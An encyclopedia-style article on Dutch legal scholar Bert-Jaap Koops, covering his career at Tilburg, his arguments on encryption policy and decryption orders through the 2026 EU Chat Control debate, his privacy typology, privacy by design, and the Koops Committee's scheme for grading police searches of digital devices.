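# Bert-Jaap Koops: career and work on law and technology

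## Who is Bert-Jaap Koops, and what has his career been?

Bert-Jaap Koops (born 1967) is a Dutch scholar of law and technology. He holds the chair in Regulation & Technology at Tilburg Law School in the Netherlands, where he belongs to the research group Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT). His main fields are cybercrime, digital methods of criminal investigation, privacy and data protection. His Tilburg University staff page lists many other interests, including DNA forensics, identity, human enhancement, robotics and neuroscience.

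Outside the Netherlands, people usually know Koops from the debate on encryption, where he argued in the late 1990s that governments should leave the technology alone, or from writing on privacy and police surveillance. People who work on the legal status of artificial intelligence are more likely to know a much-discussed 2010 article he wrote with Mireille Hildebrandt and David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle on whether the law should give rights to software agents and other artificial entities. Dutch criminal lawyers also know him as chair of the Koops Committee, the government committee on criminal investigation in the digital age, in 2017 and 2018.

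### Education and doctorate

Koops took an MSc in mathematics and an MA in literature at Groningen, and then worked for two years for the human rights organisation Amnesty International. He went on to do doctoral research on cryptography, which is encoding data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Tilburg University and Eindhoven University of Technology shared the project between their faculties of law, mathematics and technology management, according to the CV that Koops attached to his press release on *The Crypto Controversy* (1999).

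He explained his choice of subject in an interview with Computable, a Dutch trade paper for the IT sector. He said that many technical people looked almost only at technical problems and many lawyers almost only at legal ones, but cryptography involved both fields and very few people knew both well. He was a mathematician who had also trained in criminal law at Tilburg and enjoyed it, which led him to write a legal thesis. Three professors supervised it.

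Koops also continued to work on the technical side, and in 1997 he published a paper with Eric Verheul and Henk van Tilborg on "binding cryptography", an alternative to key escrow (depositing copies of encryption keys with a third party). He advertised it that April on a cryptography mailing list, together with an update of his Crypto Law Survey, a website that tracked encryption laws around the world. By 1999 the survey covered about fifty countries. People had begun to send him information without being asked, and he told Computable, with some amusement, that this was how one slowly became a sort of international authority.

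Sources disagree about the year of Koops's doctorate. KrimDok, a criminology library catalogue at the University of Tübingen, gives 1998 in its entry *Koops, Bert-Jaap 1967-*, but January 1999 has better support. Computable reported that he completed the four-year project in January, and his own press release on the "recently published" thesis is dated 13 January 1999. Schmidt, who reviewed the book, cites it as a Tilburg dissertation of 1999. The earlier year probably comes from the printed book, *The Crypto Controversy*, which one bookseller lists as published on 1 December 1998. Dutch candidates normally have the thesis printed before they defend it, so a December book is consistent with a January degree.

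### From research fellow to professor

By then Koops was already working at Tilburg's Centre for Law, Public Administration and Informatization, later renamed TILT, which he had joined as a senior research fellow in October 1998. He told Computable that he wanted to stay at the university for the next few years because he could work independently and find his own subjects there. He also described law and technology together as a large piece of fallow ground. He hoped to go deeper than he had in his thesis and ask whether legal concepts such as a signature or authentication would survive the information society, or whether lawyers needed a better framework.

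In the same interview he criticized a slogan popular with policymakers, that whatever holds offline should also hold online. He thought it was attractively simple and a good starting point, but dangerously general and "childishly naive", because the internet would change what people could find out about each other. He later co-edited *Starting Points for ICT Regulation*, a book on policy slogans.

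In March 2005 he was still an associate professor (*universitair hoofddocent*), according to the author note to Koops and Prinsen's *Glazen woning, transparant lichaam* (2005), an article on the legal protection of the home and the body. He gave his inaugural lecture, *Tendensen in opsporing en technologie. Over twee honden en een kalf* ("Trends in criminal investigation and technology: on two dogs and a calf"), in 2006. He was therefore appointed to the chair between March 2005 and the lecture, but the exact date is unclear because Dutch professors often give their inaugural lecture some months after taking up the post.

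### TILT and regulation by technology

TILT studies what its members call socio-technical change, in which technology and social practice alter each other and the law has to deal with the result. Tilburg University's *Research by TILT* describes how new technology can both unsettle existing rules and provide new ways to regulate. Mass surveillance unsettles privacy law, for example, and self-driving cars unsettle liability rules, while an authority can regulate by using artificial intelligence to make decisions. The group divides its work into clusters on regulation and governance, on fundamental rights, and on competition and innovation.

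TILT is a large group for a law faculty. *Tilburg University*, a profile on the European research platform EU-Citizen.Science, lists more than fifty researchers from over nineteen countries, including lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists. According to the same profile, TILT merged in 2019 with TILEC, Tilburg's centre for law and economics, to form the department of Law, Technology, Markets, and Society (LTMS). The older name stayed in use. Tilburg University announced a new cyber security course for professionals under the name TILT in June 2023, and its staff page places Koops at TILT.

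Scholars use the terms "regulation by technology" and "code as law" for any attempt to steer behaviour through the design of a device or program instead of through a legal rule. A speed limit is a legal rule, so drivers can break it and may have to pay a fine afterwards. An engine limiter that keeps the car below the speed limit is regulation by technology. It is attractive because nobody has to enforce it. But a driver rushing someone to hospital cannot override it, and no judge considers the case before the limiter cuts in. Whoever designs the device has in effect made the rule, perhaps without any of the public debate that comes before a statute.

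The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig made the idea of regulation by technology famous in his 1999 book *Code*. Koops's colleague Ronald Leenes accepted a professorship in "regulation by technology" at Tilburg in April 2010 with the inaugural lecture *Harde lessen* ("Hard lessons"). According to its subtitle, the lecture was a defence of technology as an instrument of regulation.

Koops's own chair has the wider title. His account of power shows why he takes design seriously. In *Law, Technology, and Shifting Power Relations* (2010), he starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Koops then broadens "getting to do" to include the effects of culture, institutions and architecture. His standard example is the Panopticon, the prison in which inmates discipline themselves because a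 guard may be watching at any moment. On this view, the layout of a building or a computer system can exercise power over people without anyone giving an order, so lawyers should examine it too.

The same technique can also protect people. "Privacy by design" means building privacy safeguards into a product from the start. In the NIAS project description *Privacy by Design*, Koops says he wants to connect legal concepts, such as proportionality, with things an engineer can set, such as defaults, access rights and the level of detail in the data. A simple example would be a weather app that receives the user's town but never the street address. During his research fellowship in 2016 and 2017, Koops studied whether legal concepts can be translated this way in harder cases.

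### Grants and fellowships

The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded most of this research. Its competitive personal grants have three stages. The Veni is for researchers who have recently completed a doctorate, the Vidi for those ready to develop their own line of research, and the Vici for senior researchers who want to build a group. Koops received a personal postdoctoral grant in 1999, a Vidi in 2003 and a Vici in 2014. The 1999 grant predates the Veni name, but Tilburg University counts it as the first stage and describes him as one of the few Dutch researchers to have received all three.

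The VIDI grant almost certainly funded his work on technology and power. Koops does not name the grant in the 2010 article, but he thanks NWO for its funding and says the article concludes a five-year project on "law, technology, and shifting balances of power" with co-researchers Colette Cuijpers and Merel Prinsen. The VIDI is the only one of his three grants that fits those dates.

The project began from a feature of legal systems that Koops calls inequality compensation. The law treats citizens, employees and consumers as the weaker party in their dealings with the police, employers and businesses, and gives them extra rights simply because they belong to that class. This made sense when it was obvious who was stronger, but information technology has made that less clear. Consumers can compare prices and warn each other about bad sellers, while sellers build profiles of consumers. Koops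 compared the United States and the Netherlands through case studies that included DNA forensics, the interception of telecommunications, workplace monitoring and behavioural advertising. In law enforcement, he found a fairly clear shift in favour of governments, which had embraced an enormous growth in their capacity to trace people while citizens had gained nothing comparable.

The VICI grant was worth €1.5 million. It would let Koops set up his own research group for five years, with two foreign doctoral students, and compare eight countries, according to *Reinventing privacy because of smart phones and Google Glass* (Witlox, 2014), an article in the Tilburg magazine *Univers*. The research was about how to protect privacy without tying the protection to a particular place.

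The Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS) named Koops Distinguished Lorentz Fellow for 2016/17. The award goes to a leading researcher whose work joins the humanities and social sciences with the natural and technological sciences. It included a residence at NIAS from September 2016 to June 2017, an international workshop at the Lorentz Center, and a personal prize of €10,000 (*Distinguished Lorentz Fellowship 2016/17 awarded to Bert-Jaap Koops*, 2016).

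From 2005 to 2010, Koops belonged to De Jonge Akademie, the branch of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences for younger researchers. From January 2009 to October 2017, he also sat on the advisory board of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for digital rights. That role is relevant to assessing his views on police powers, as is his contact with government. He told Witlox that he often discussed gaps in the law with policymakers at the justice ministry.

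### Collaborators

Koops wrote much of his work with others, and some arguments credited to him belong to a group. He and Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch lawyer and philosopher, published two articles together in 2010. One, in the *Modern Law Review*, concerns "ambient law", the idea that legal protection against automated profiling should be part of the smart environment that does the profiling. They wrote the other, the article on artificial entities, with Jaquet-Chiffelle, a Swiss mathematician.

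Koops edited the comparative study *Constitutional Rights and New Technologies* with Leenes and Paul de Hert, a Belgian legal scholar who works on human rights and criminal law. Koops and De Hert also wrote *Van privacyparadijs tot controlestaat* ("From privacy paradise to control state"), a 2007 study of crime-fighting and counter-terrorism in the Netherlands, with Vedder and van der Wees. TILT produced the study with the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies the social effects of technology. Eleni Kosta, a specialist in technology law and human rights at Tilburg, worked with Koops on encryption policy and was on the same research team as him in 2022.

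The group in the VICI years was younger and more varied in academic background. Bryce Newell came from law and information science, and Tjerk Timan from the social study of technology. They edited *Privacy in Public Space* with Koops. Maša Galič, a legal scholar, wrote her doctoral thesis at Tilburg on surveillance and privacy in smart cities. She later edited a special issue of a journal with Koops and Lonneke Stevens, a professor of criminal law.

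### Current position

In March 2026, Tilburg University's research portal still listed Koops as "prof.dr.", with an office in the Montesquieu Building. It gave no end date for his professorship.

Koops has also worked as a freelance art historian, under the name Artesto, since 1 October 2022, following an internship at the Dordrechts Museum, an art museum, from April to June that year. His legal research continued alongside this for at least a while. The portal lists him as co-investigator on a project that ran from September 2022 to May 2023, and as one of forty researchers in a programme that ended in December 2023. His later publications include a 2021 chapter on the future of Dutch criminal procedure, Stevens and Koops's *Naar een strafvordering 2030 and beyond*, in a volume in honour of the Tilburg criminal lawyer Marc Groenhuijsen.

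## Should governments guarantee the police access to encrypted data?

Banks and online shops need encryption to keep payments safe, and ordinary people use it to keep letters and conversations private, but it works just as well for criminals. Police who tap a suspect's encrypted phone calls hear only noise, and if they search his encrypted computer, they find files they can't read. In his doctoral thesis, *The Crypto Controversy*, Koops concluded that governments should do nothing about this for the time being.

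### The options

One policy was to permit only encryption that gives the police access. Koops called such designs LEAK systems, short for Law-Enforcement Access to Keys. The best-known example is key escrow, in which users deposit a copy of their key and the police can collect it with a warrant. Koops had worked on one LEAK design himself, the binding cryptography of 1997, but in his press release of January 1999 he rejected LEAK systems because secure ones were not yet available and criminals would avoid any program they knew to contain a back door.

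Some critics also objected that depositing a key forces people to help convict themselves. Koops (1999) disagreed in *Crypto and Self-Incrimination FAQ*, arguing that a LEAK law applies to citizens at large, most of whom are not suspects, and that nobody has to send incriminating messages through the system. He compared it with tax law, which requires people to keep books that an inspector can check.

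Koops thought that a decryption order, a legal command to unlock data that is already encrypted, offered the police very little because suspects have a right not to incriminate themselves. According to Computable, he also thought that convicting someone for refusing to comply would conflict with the presumption of innocence.

The police could also bypass the encryption. They could aim a directional microphone at a room, reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from the radiation the screen gives off, or send in an infiltrator. Koops accepted that these methods would give the police some leeway if wiretaps stopped working, but he rejected them as serious invasions of privacy.

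That left what he called the zero option. Koops argued that the government should deliberately adopt a policy of not regulating encryption for the benefit of the police, and should review it periodically as crime and cryptography changed. The police might have to get used to not learning everything they needed from wiretaps. He summed this up in the slogan "if there is no solution, there is no problem either", which overstates his argument, since prosecutors who cannot read the evidence still have a problem. He had argued that every available remedy did more harm than good.

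### The veil of ignorance

To choose among these policies, Koops adapted a thought experiment from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know how societies work in general, but not whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill. They therefore cannot rig the rules in their own favour, and they all have a reason to care about the worst position because they may end up in it. The interviewer for Computable compared this to two people sharing something fairly by having one divide it and the other choose.

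Koops imagined a conference at which an individual user of encryption, a business user, a police officer and a suspect have to agree on a policy. They all have the same information, but none knows which role he will have when the meeting ends. Schmidt (2000), a specialist in law and informatics at Leiden who reviewed the thesis, mentions a fifth role, the "crypto criminal", whom Koops excluded from the discussion as untrustworthy. The suspect is included, presumably because he may be innocent.

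The participants begin by agreeing on four basic rights, in this order:

1. privacy, including confidential communication;
2. a fair trial;
3. the legal order, including freedom from crime;
4. economic development.

They also accept two rules. A policy may infringe a basic right only for the sake of another basic right, not merely because the policy is practical or desirable. A right higher on the list counts for more than a lower one. Next they identify the weakest party, whose position is important in finding a just solution. Koops identified this party as the law-abiding user of encryption. Finally, they test each policy against the list.

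The result depends mostly on the participants' ranking of rights, which puts privacy first, a fair trial second and freedom from crime third. Every form of police access serves freedom from crime, but built-in access and bugging reduce privacy, and decryption orders weaken the right to a fair trial. Only the zero option affects neither of the two higher-ranked rights. If the participants had ranked freedom from crime first, the same comparison could have favoured police access.

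Koops defended the ranking in his interview with Computable. He said that nobody may give away another person's privacy, and that society would otherwise drift towards Orwellian conditions. He called privacy an absolute right, which is hard to reconcile with his own rule that one basic right can justify infringing another. When the interviewer suggested that an ombudsman could hear complaints from people whom the police had wrongly spied on, Koops asked what the sanction would be, since one could hardly jail a police officer for a mistake. He thought citizens would give something up and get nothing in return.

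### Schmidt's criticism

Schmidt admired the descriptive part of the book. He found the account of the technology remarkably clear, and he recommended the chapters on the policy options to anyone interested in the tension between legal protection and criminal investigation. He thought the book fully achieved Koops's stated aim of giving each camp some understanding of the other.

Schmidt thought the book failed in its other aim, which was to show how one should balance interests. He found the method so underspecified that one could defend any outcome with it. His main example was the choice of the weakest party. He could not see why the law-abiding user of encryption had more to lose than the suspect, or why no party represented the largest group, law-abiding people who used the internet without encrypting anything. Koops made these choices at the start, and they influenced the result. Schmidt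 also thought the book lacked a comparison with other methods, such as the tests that courts have developed for reviewing legislation against a constitution.

Koops had anticipated some of this criticism. In passages that Schmidt quotes, he complained that writers too often list options and criteria and then "jump" to the option they say best balances the interests, without showing how they got there. He granted that the Rawls procedure was also open to discussion, but he thought it showed the choices and was preferable to what most studies did. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, because Schmidt could attack the choice of the weakest party thanks to Koops having written it down. But the procedure does not justify the choices it shows, so it gives a reader who ranks freedom from crime above privacy no reason to think he is wrong.

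Much of the conclusion does not depend on Rawls. The case against built-in access rests mainly on two factual claims, that nobody could build it securely and that criminals would avoid it. If both are true, built-in access would do more harm than good under almost any ranking of rights. The case against decryption orders is also partly practical, and Koops developed that part the following year. His rejection of microphones and the interception of screen radiation does depend on the ranking. Someone who gives more weight to fighting crime could leave encryption unrestricted and still let the police bug a room with a warrant.

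### Decryption orders and the right to silence

Koops tracked new legislation in his Crypto Law Survey. In August 1999 he knew of no country that required suspects to decrypt data, but several governments had proposed decryption orders, and he referred readers to the survey's entries on Belgium, Canada, Finland and the United Kingdom.

The legal difficulty is the privilege against self-incrimination, under which the authorities may not force a suspect to provide evidence against himself. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights explained that the privilege mainly protects the suspect's will to remain silent. It does not cover material that exists independently of his will, so the police may take a blood sample from a drunk driver or obtain documents with a warrant.

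Koops (2000), in *Commanding Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, pointed out that a password is hard to place on either side of that line. It resembles a physical key because it either works or does not, and the suspect cannot change that by willpower. Yet it usually exists only in his mind, and giving it reveals that he knows it. Koops concluded that an order to a suspect always infringes the privilege. Unless it is already certain that the suspect knows the password, the order also infringes the strongest part of the privilege, the protection against forced testimony.

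Legislatures can still decide that an infringement is justified, and Koops arranged the possible laws from mild to severe. The mildest exempts suspects. This was Dutch law at the time, and other people who refused an order to give the police access faced at most three months in prison. Under stricter versions, suspects have to comply, but either the police may not use the results in their investigation or the prosecutor may not use them in court. Under the most severe version, all the results can be used as evidence. A Dutch draft of 1998 would have extended the order to suspects if there was grave evidence against them and the need was urgent, but the minister dropped the proposal after lawyers protested.

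The British government went further in a draft bill of July 1999, which threatened up to two years in prison for anyone who did not hand over a key and could not show that they did not have it. To demonstrate the problem, the campaign group Stand encrypted a confession to a crime with keys made out in the name of the Home Secretary, Jack Straw. It sent him the confession, informed the police and destroyed the keys. Under the bill, Straw would have been liable to prison unless he could prove that he had never known the key.

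Koops thought that a state could punish only people who wilfully refuse to decrypt, so the police would have to show that the suspect could do so. (A few months earlier, in the FAQ, he had still put the burden on the owner of stored files to explain why he could not open them.) A suspect can always say that he has forgotten the password, which is very hard to refute. A calculating criminal can also prepare by changing his keys often, backdating his files, or using software with "perfect forward secrecy", which destroys the key after each conversation so that nobody can reconstruct it.

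A suspect can even hand over a false key. In the FAQ, Koops encrypted "twelve tons of dope" by adding the letters of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" to those of the message. He then gave a different key that turned the same scrambled text into "long live the queen". The police could not tell from the text alone which key was real.

An order of this kind therefore works worst against the criminals whom the police most want to catch. Koops did not rule it out completely, but he wrote that it would need very strong arguments, for example that encryption was blocking many prosecutions for serious crimes and there was no other way to get the evidence. In January 2000 he thought this was far from the case. Oddly, he calls a decryption order the only way to really solve the problem in the article, and then predicts that it will probably not work against suspects. Together, the two statements amount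 to the conclusion of his thesis, that there was no real solution.

### Lessons from the "cryptowars"

Not all governments followed his advice. Britain enacted its power to demand keys later in 2000, in the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act. *Looking for some light through the lens of "cryptowar" history* (Koops and Kosta, 2018) describes an "Interbellum" between two conflicts, marked by the rise of such powers. The First Cryptowars, in the 1990s, were about back doors. That debate reopened in the Second Cryptowars, in the 2010s, when companies began to offer end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages because only the sender and receiver hold the keys.

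Koops and Kosta found fundamental flaws in both back doors and decryption orders, as Koops had in 1999. Their new recommendation was legal hacking, which they argued could be the only realistic option left, provided that the law takes sufficient account of human rights. The police, with legal authority, break into a suspect's phone or computer and can then read messages before the device encrypts them or after it decrypts them.

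Hacking goes around the encryption, like the use of microphones and screen radiation that Koops had rejected in his thesis. It can be far more invasive than either, because a phone holds so much of its owner's life. The joint article therefore departs from the zero option where the 1999 conclusion depended most on ranking privacy first. But Koops and Kosta still leave the encryption alone, and the police have to target particular devices.

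### The dispute in 2026

The Dutch government came close to the zero option in January 2016, when the cabinet decided not to restrict the development, availability or use of encryption by law for the time being. In *Essence of Encryption*, Veen (2017) studied how the Dutch position developed amid terrorist attacks in the European Union and prominent police cases in the United States.

The main dispute has since moved to the EU. Koops had told Computable that any legal solution had to be national because laws differed so much with national culture, but that no longer holds, since an EU regulation applies directly in every member state. In April 2025 the European Commission presented ProtectEU, a security strategy that included plans for lawful police access to encrypted data, according to PC Format's *Unia Europejska* (2025).

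The most urgent proposal is a regulation against child sexual abuse, which its opponents call "Chat Control". The Commission's original 2022 version included scanning encrypted messages. In July 2026 the European Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats from a temporary scanning scheme (Euronews, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, 2026). Two weeks later the member states adopted the scheme (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). It lets messaging services look for abuse material voluntarily but exempts apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, so EU law on scanning does not currently affect end-to-end encryption.

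The permanent rules were still under negotiation in early December 2026, with a final round planned for 8 December. According to the anoni.net community (2026), in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, the negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out in late November. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, then reported on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of member state governments. The German Bar Association warned that the proposal would remove explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reported that Parliament wants surveillance only of specific targets and with a judge's approval, but that the Council and the Commission disagree.

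The Bar Association fears that the Irish text would allow client-side scanning, in which a program on the phone checks a picture before encrypting it. Koops's 1999 list did not include this technique. The police would not need a copy of the key, so the objection to insecure key storage does not apply directly. But the program would examine the messages of people who are not suspected of anything, which is a serious intrusion on privacy by Koops's ranking.

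His technical doubts about built-in access have held up better. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the scanning plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter opposing them. Schneier (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and "Going Dark"*, points to a new legal article which concludes that any broad limit on end-to-end encryption would seriously damage cybersecurity and commerce. The claim that criminals would avoid a back door is weaker than it was in 1999, when people had to seek out encryption and install it, because encryption now comes with ordinary messaging apps. Careful criminals would still switch to another program, but careless ones might not, so a back door could now catch more people than Koops allowed for.

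Koops anticipated this change in his thesis, where he predicted that encryption would have its greatest impact once it became part of general software such as browsers. In 2000 he wrote that encryption had truly obstructed very few investigations, but that this might change significantly if it were built into operating systems and mail programs. By his own condition, the zero option is now due for review. Such a review would need the evidence Koops wanted governments to fund, empirical studies of how often encryption hampers investigations. The one study he cited was preliminary, and there were no Dutch figures.

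## How should the law protect privacy when private life moves onto phones and networks?

A phone can expose its owner's private life to the police. Koops told Witlox in 2014 that people used to keep their letters, books, photographs and diaries at home, where the police needed a search warrant to go through them. Now, he said, people carry the same things on their phones, and when the police arrest someone in the street, they can take his phone and read it without entering his home.

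Koops did not know how often this happened but thought it was probably rare. In 2021, Stevens and Koops wrote that a suspect's computer, or at least smartphone, was relevant in almost every investigation.

### A home without walls

Koops called his answer "Inviolability of the Home 2.0". The law would continue to protect what people used to keep at home, but the protection would no longer depend on where they kept it. His VICI project, which ran from July 2014 to July 2019, compared legal systems to find ways to do this. Tilburg University's *Privacy in the 21st century* describes the project's aim as "reinventing physical-space privacy" in response to mobile devices, cloud computing and surveillance.

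A legislature could follow the slogan by treating the phone itself as a kind of home, so that every search needs the same approval as a house search. Or it could instead base protection on how much of a person's life a search would reveal, regardless of the object searched. Koops had to address this choice a few years later, when he advised the Dutch government.

### The types of privacy

Before legislators can detach privacy from the home, they need to know what else it consists of. In *A Typology of Privacy*, Koops, Newell and colleagues (2017) set out to classify privacy itself, whereas the best-known earlier scheme, by the American lawyer Daniel Solove, lists harmful activities such as surveillance and blackmail. The Tilburg team also thought that scholars since the 1960s had concentrated too much on informational privacy, which concerns the collection and use of information about a person.

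Koops and his colleagues collected existing classifications of privacy, compared the constitutions of nine countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovenia), and studied what scholars in those countries had written on the subject. They identified eight basic types of privacy and arranged them along two dimensions. One runs from solitude to life in public, and the other separates the freedom to be left alone from the freedom to develop oneself.

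A police search of a smartphone can affect all eight:

| Type of privacy | What it protects | Example in a phone search |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | The body, against touch and restraint | An officer presses the suspect's finger on the sensor to unlock the phone |
| Intellectual | Thoughts and the forming of opinions | A diary or reading list |
| Spatial | The home and other private places | Photographs taken in a bedroom |
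| Decisional | Intimate choices, for example about having children | Messages to a fertility clinic |
| Communicational | Conversations and letters | Chats and emails |
| Associational | The choice of friends and groups | Contacts and group chats |
| Proprietary | The use of belongings to keep things out of sight | The locked phone itself |
| Behavioural | Going about in public without attracting attention | A record of the owner's movements |

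The team added informational privacy as a ninth type, which overlaps with all eight others but does not replace them. In the first row, for example, an officer who forces a suspect's finger onto the sensor intrudes on bodily privacy even if the phone turns out to be empty. If he instead reads the suspect's heart rate in a running app, he learns about the body without touching it. Rules that dealt only with data would not cover the first case.

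The typology therefore helps a lawyer see which interests a search affects, but not how badly it affects them. Glancing at one name in a contact list and copying the whole list both concern associational privacy, but copying the list is far more serious. Koops and colleagues did not try to measure severity, since their aim was mainly descriptive.

Their method also has a weakness, because they assumed that the most important types of privacy would appear in constitutions in some form. Koops had started the project because he thought the law was out of date, and constitutions are unlikely to include interests that new technology has only just created. The study of scholarship reduces this problem, though all nine countries are in Europe or North America.

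Galič (2019), in *Surveillance and privacy in smart cities and living labs*, drew on the typology for a harder setting than the home. Her main example is Stratumseind, a street in Eindhoven with sound sensors and with cameras that can count people and detect their mood and walking patterns. Among other things, she considers how close scrutiny and exclusion threaten associational privacy there. The thesis shows that the typology is useful in a public place, but it is not an independent test because Koops and Kosta supervised it.

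The 2017 article deliberately did not define privacy. In *Unity in Privacy Diversity*, Koops and Galič later proposed "having spaces in which you can be yourselves" as a working definition. The plural "yourselves" fits the idea that a person may be one self at work and another among friends.

### Can engineers build privacy rules into software?

Koops doubted that better laws would be enough to protect privacy. Cameras, smart televisions and toys record people in so many ways that no authority can check them all. Privacy by design seemed to offer a solution. In 2012 the European Commission included it in its draft of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but did not explain how companies should apply it.

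On the most ambitious reading of privacy by design, programmers would write the legal rules directly into a system so that it could not break them. Koops and Leenes identified five complications with this reading and concluded that privacy regulation cannot be "hardcoded". They thought encouraging the right attitude in the people who build and run the systems would be more productive.

One rule that is hard to translate into code is purpose limitation, which Koops had also discussed in a 2011 article. An organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. Suppose an online shop records a customer's address to deliver a toaster. A programmer can easily make the system refuse any request not labelled "delivery". Then the manufacturer discovers that the toaster can catch fire, and the shop wants to warn everyone who bought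 one. Most people would probably find this compatible with the original purpose, but the system would block it. If the programmer adds an exception for "customer service", somebody may use it to send advertisements. Deciding whether a use is incompatible requires judgement about each new case, and the programmer cannot foresee them all.

In *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann (2021) prefer systems that keep data protection settings separate from the program, so that people can inspect and change them. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but someone still has to decide what is allowed in each case.

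Koops took a more hopeful approach in his Lorentz project of 2016 and 2017. He admitted that privacy by design had worked in very few real cases and might prove impossible. "But we need it, so we must try to make it possible," he told NIAS. The project was also less rigid than the plan he had rejected with Leenes. A default setting that limits what a system collects, for example, does not require the system to decide every hard case. Koops wanted to translate legal rules into technology, but he also expected work on design to change how lawyers understood those rules.

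EU law has since made some effort of this kind compulsory. Article 25 of the final GDPR requires organisations to build the core principles of data protection into the design of their systems (Bygrave, 2017, *Data Protection by Design and by Default*).

### The Koops Committee

The Dutch government was preparing a new Code of Criminal Procedure to replace the one from 1926. In February 2017 it published a draft of Book 2, which covers criminal investigation. The draft would have required the police to get an order from a public prosecutor every time they examined any digital device. It also used the term "seizing" for data, although owners still have their data after the police copy them.

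Two months later the Supreme Court took a different approach to smartphones. The police could examine a seized phone under their general powers of seizure, but the search could be unlawful if it gave a more or less complete picture of the owner's personal life, according to the summary by members of parliament Groothuizen and Verhoeven (2017) in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*.

The minister then set up the Koops Committee through the decree *Instellingsbesluit Commissie modernisering opsporingsonderzoek in het digitale tijdperk* (2017) to examine whether the draft powers would survive technological change, whether "seizure" of data was workable, and whether the Supreme Court's ruling called for changes. The members came from the investigative services, the prosecution service, the courts, the bar and universities.

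*Regulering van opsporingsbevoegdheden in een digitale omgeving*, published in June 2018, made 72 recommendations. It advised the government to drop the idea of seizing data and explained why the old way of grading police powers no longer worked. The law treated a house search as serious and a car search as fairly minor because people kept their most personal papers at home. But the police may now find a tablet in the car, and a smart energy meter can reveal what happens in the house.

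The committee proposed to grade searches by the picture of a person's life that they could produce:

1. If a search is not "systematic", a police officer may carry it out on his own authority.
2. If it is systematic, the officer normally needs an order from a prosecutor. A search is systematic if it is reasonably foreseeable that it could give a more or less complete picture of certain aspects of someone's private life.
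3. If it is "intrusively systematic", an investigating judge, who supervises parts of a criminal investigation before the trial, must also authorise it. This applies if the foreseeable picture is either deep, because it shows an essential part of the person's life, or broad, because it covers many parts.

"Systematic" has an unusual meaning here, since a single quick search can qualify. The committee compared the method to a mosaic, in which separate stones show little but together form a portrait. A portrait can be intrusive because it reveals the sitter's inner life through his eyes, as a Rembrandt does, or because it shows him from head to toe.

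Some committee members wanted a judge to approve every smartphone search, because they thought phones deserved a "digital" right to the home. Others wanted a judge's approval only for material covered by professional secrecy, such as letters to a lawyer. The committee thought the first rule too strict and the second too weak. It also found it hard to write a lasting definition of a smartphone, so it did not extend the right to the home to phones. Its scheme is still close to Koops's original idea, because the protection does not depend on the place or the device.

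### One phone at three levels

Suppose the police arrest a man for dealing drugs and find a phone on him. An officer looks at the last photograph to decide whether the phone is worth seizing. This can fall below the threshold at which he would need permission.

The committee concluded that an officer who wants to copy everything on a device needs a prosecutor's order. It considered such copying systematic even if nobody has yet read the copy, because the police could search it repeatedly and perhaps use it in other cases. Some members would have let the officer make the copy without an order and seek one only before examining it. The committee kept the stricter rule, but allowed an officer to freeze data temporarily if they might otherwise disappear.

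Privacy by design could change this result. The committee would let an officer make the copy without an order if tested technology kept the copy out of the ordinary police systems, restricted access to authorised officers on that case and ensured its destruction afterwards. The officer would still need the prosecutor's approval to search the contents systematically.

Next, detectives look for messages about drugs in a few apps. A prosecutor's order is normally enough for this, because they are unlikely to come across the man's kosher recipes, political "likes" or fitness data. If they instead search the whole phone using general terms, they are much more likely to uncover an essential part of his life and may need a judge's approval. They always need that approval if they expect to read material covered by professional secrecy.

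The test can depart from the list of "sensitive" data in privacy law. If a suspect's religion is already widely known, a recipe that hints at it reveals little. The committee also imagined a street gang member who secretly listens to the sentimental singer Jan Smit and reads regional novels. Neither fact is legally sensitive, but both may be important to his sense of who he is.

The police have to apply the test before they search. If they find something intimate that they could not reasonably have expected, that does not make the search unlawful. This is fair to the officer, who cannot know what he will find, but it makes the protection depend heavily on officers predicting honestly what a search will reveal. Some members of the committee also worried that the criterion was too vague for daily use. The committee deliberately left it abstract because it expected concrete factors to become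 outdated. It asked the government to supply examples in the explanatory memorandum.

### Reactions from the police and the courts

In October 2018 the government sent out a revised bill that adopted part of the report. In their *Consultatieadvies onderdeel opsporing in een digitale omgeving modernisering Wetboek van Strafvordering* (2018), the police welcomed the new threshold because some devices hold so little personal information that even a complete search is harmless. They also supported the committee's plan for a permanent body of technical and legal advisers, but objected to needing a judge's approval to keep delaying notice to people whose data they have copied.

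The Raad voor de rechtspraak, the judges' advisory body, was more critical. In its *Advies inzake concept-voorstel opsporing in een digitale omgeving modernisering Wetboek van Strafvordering* (2018), it complained that the bill reduced the role of the investigating judge, who would be needed only if the police foresaw a very serious intrusion. It wanted the Code itself to define "systematic" and "intrusively systematic", while the police preferred to leave the definitions in the memorandum, where the courts could develop them more easily.

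The Raad voor de rechtspraak also questioned a new power to unlock a suspect's phone with his finger against his will. The government compared this to taking a DNA sample, but unlocking a phone can reveal far more information. A suspect could still refuse to give his password, although it would give access to the same data.

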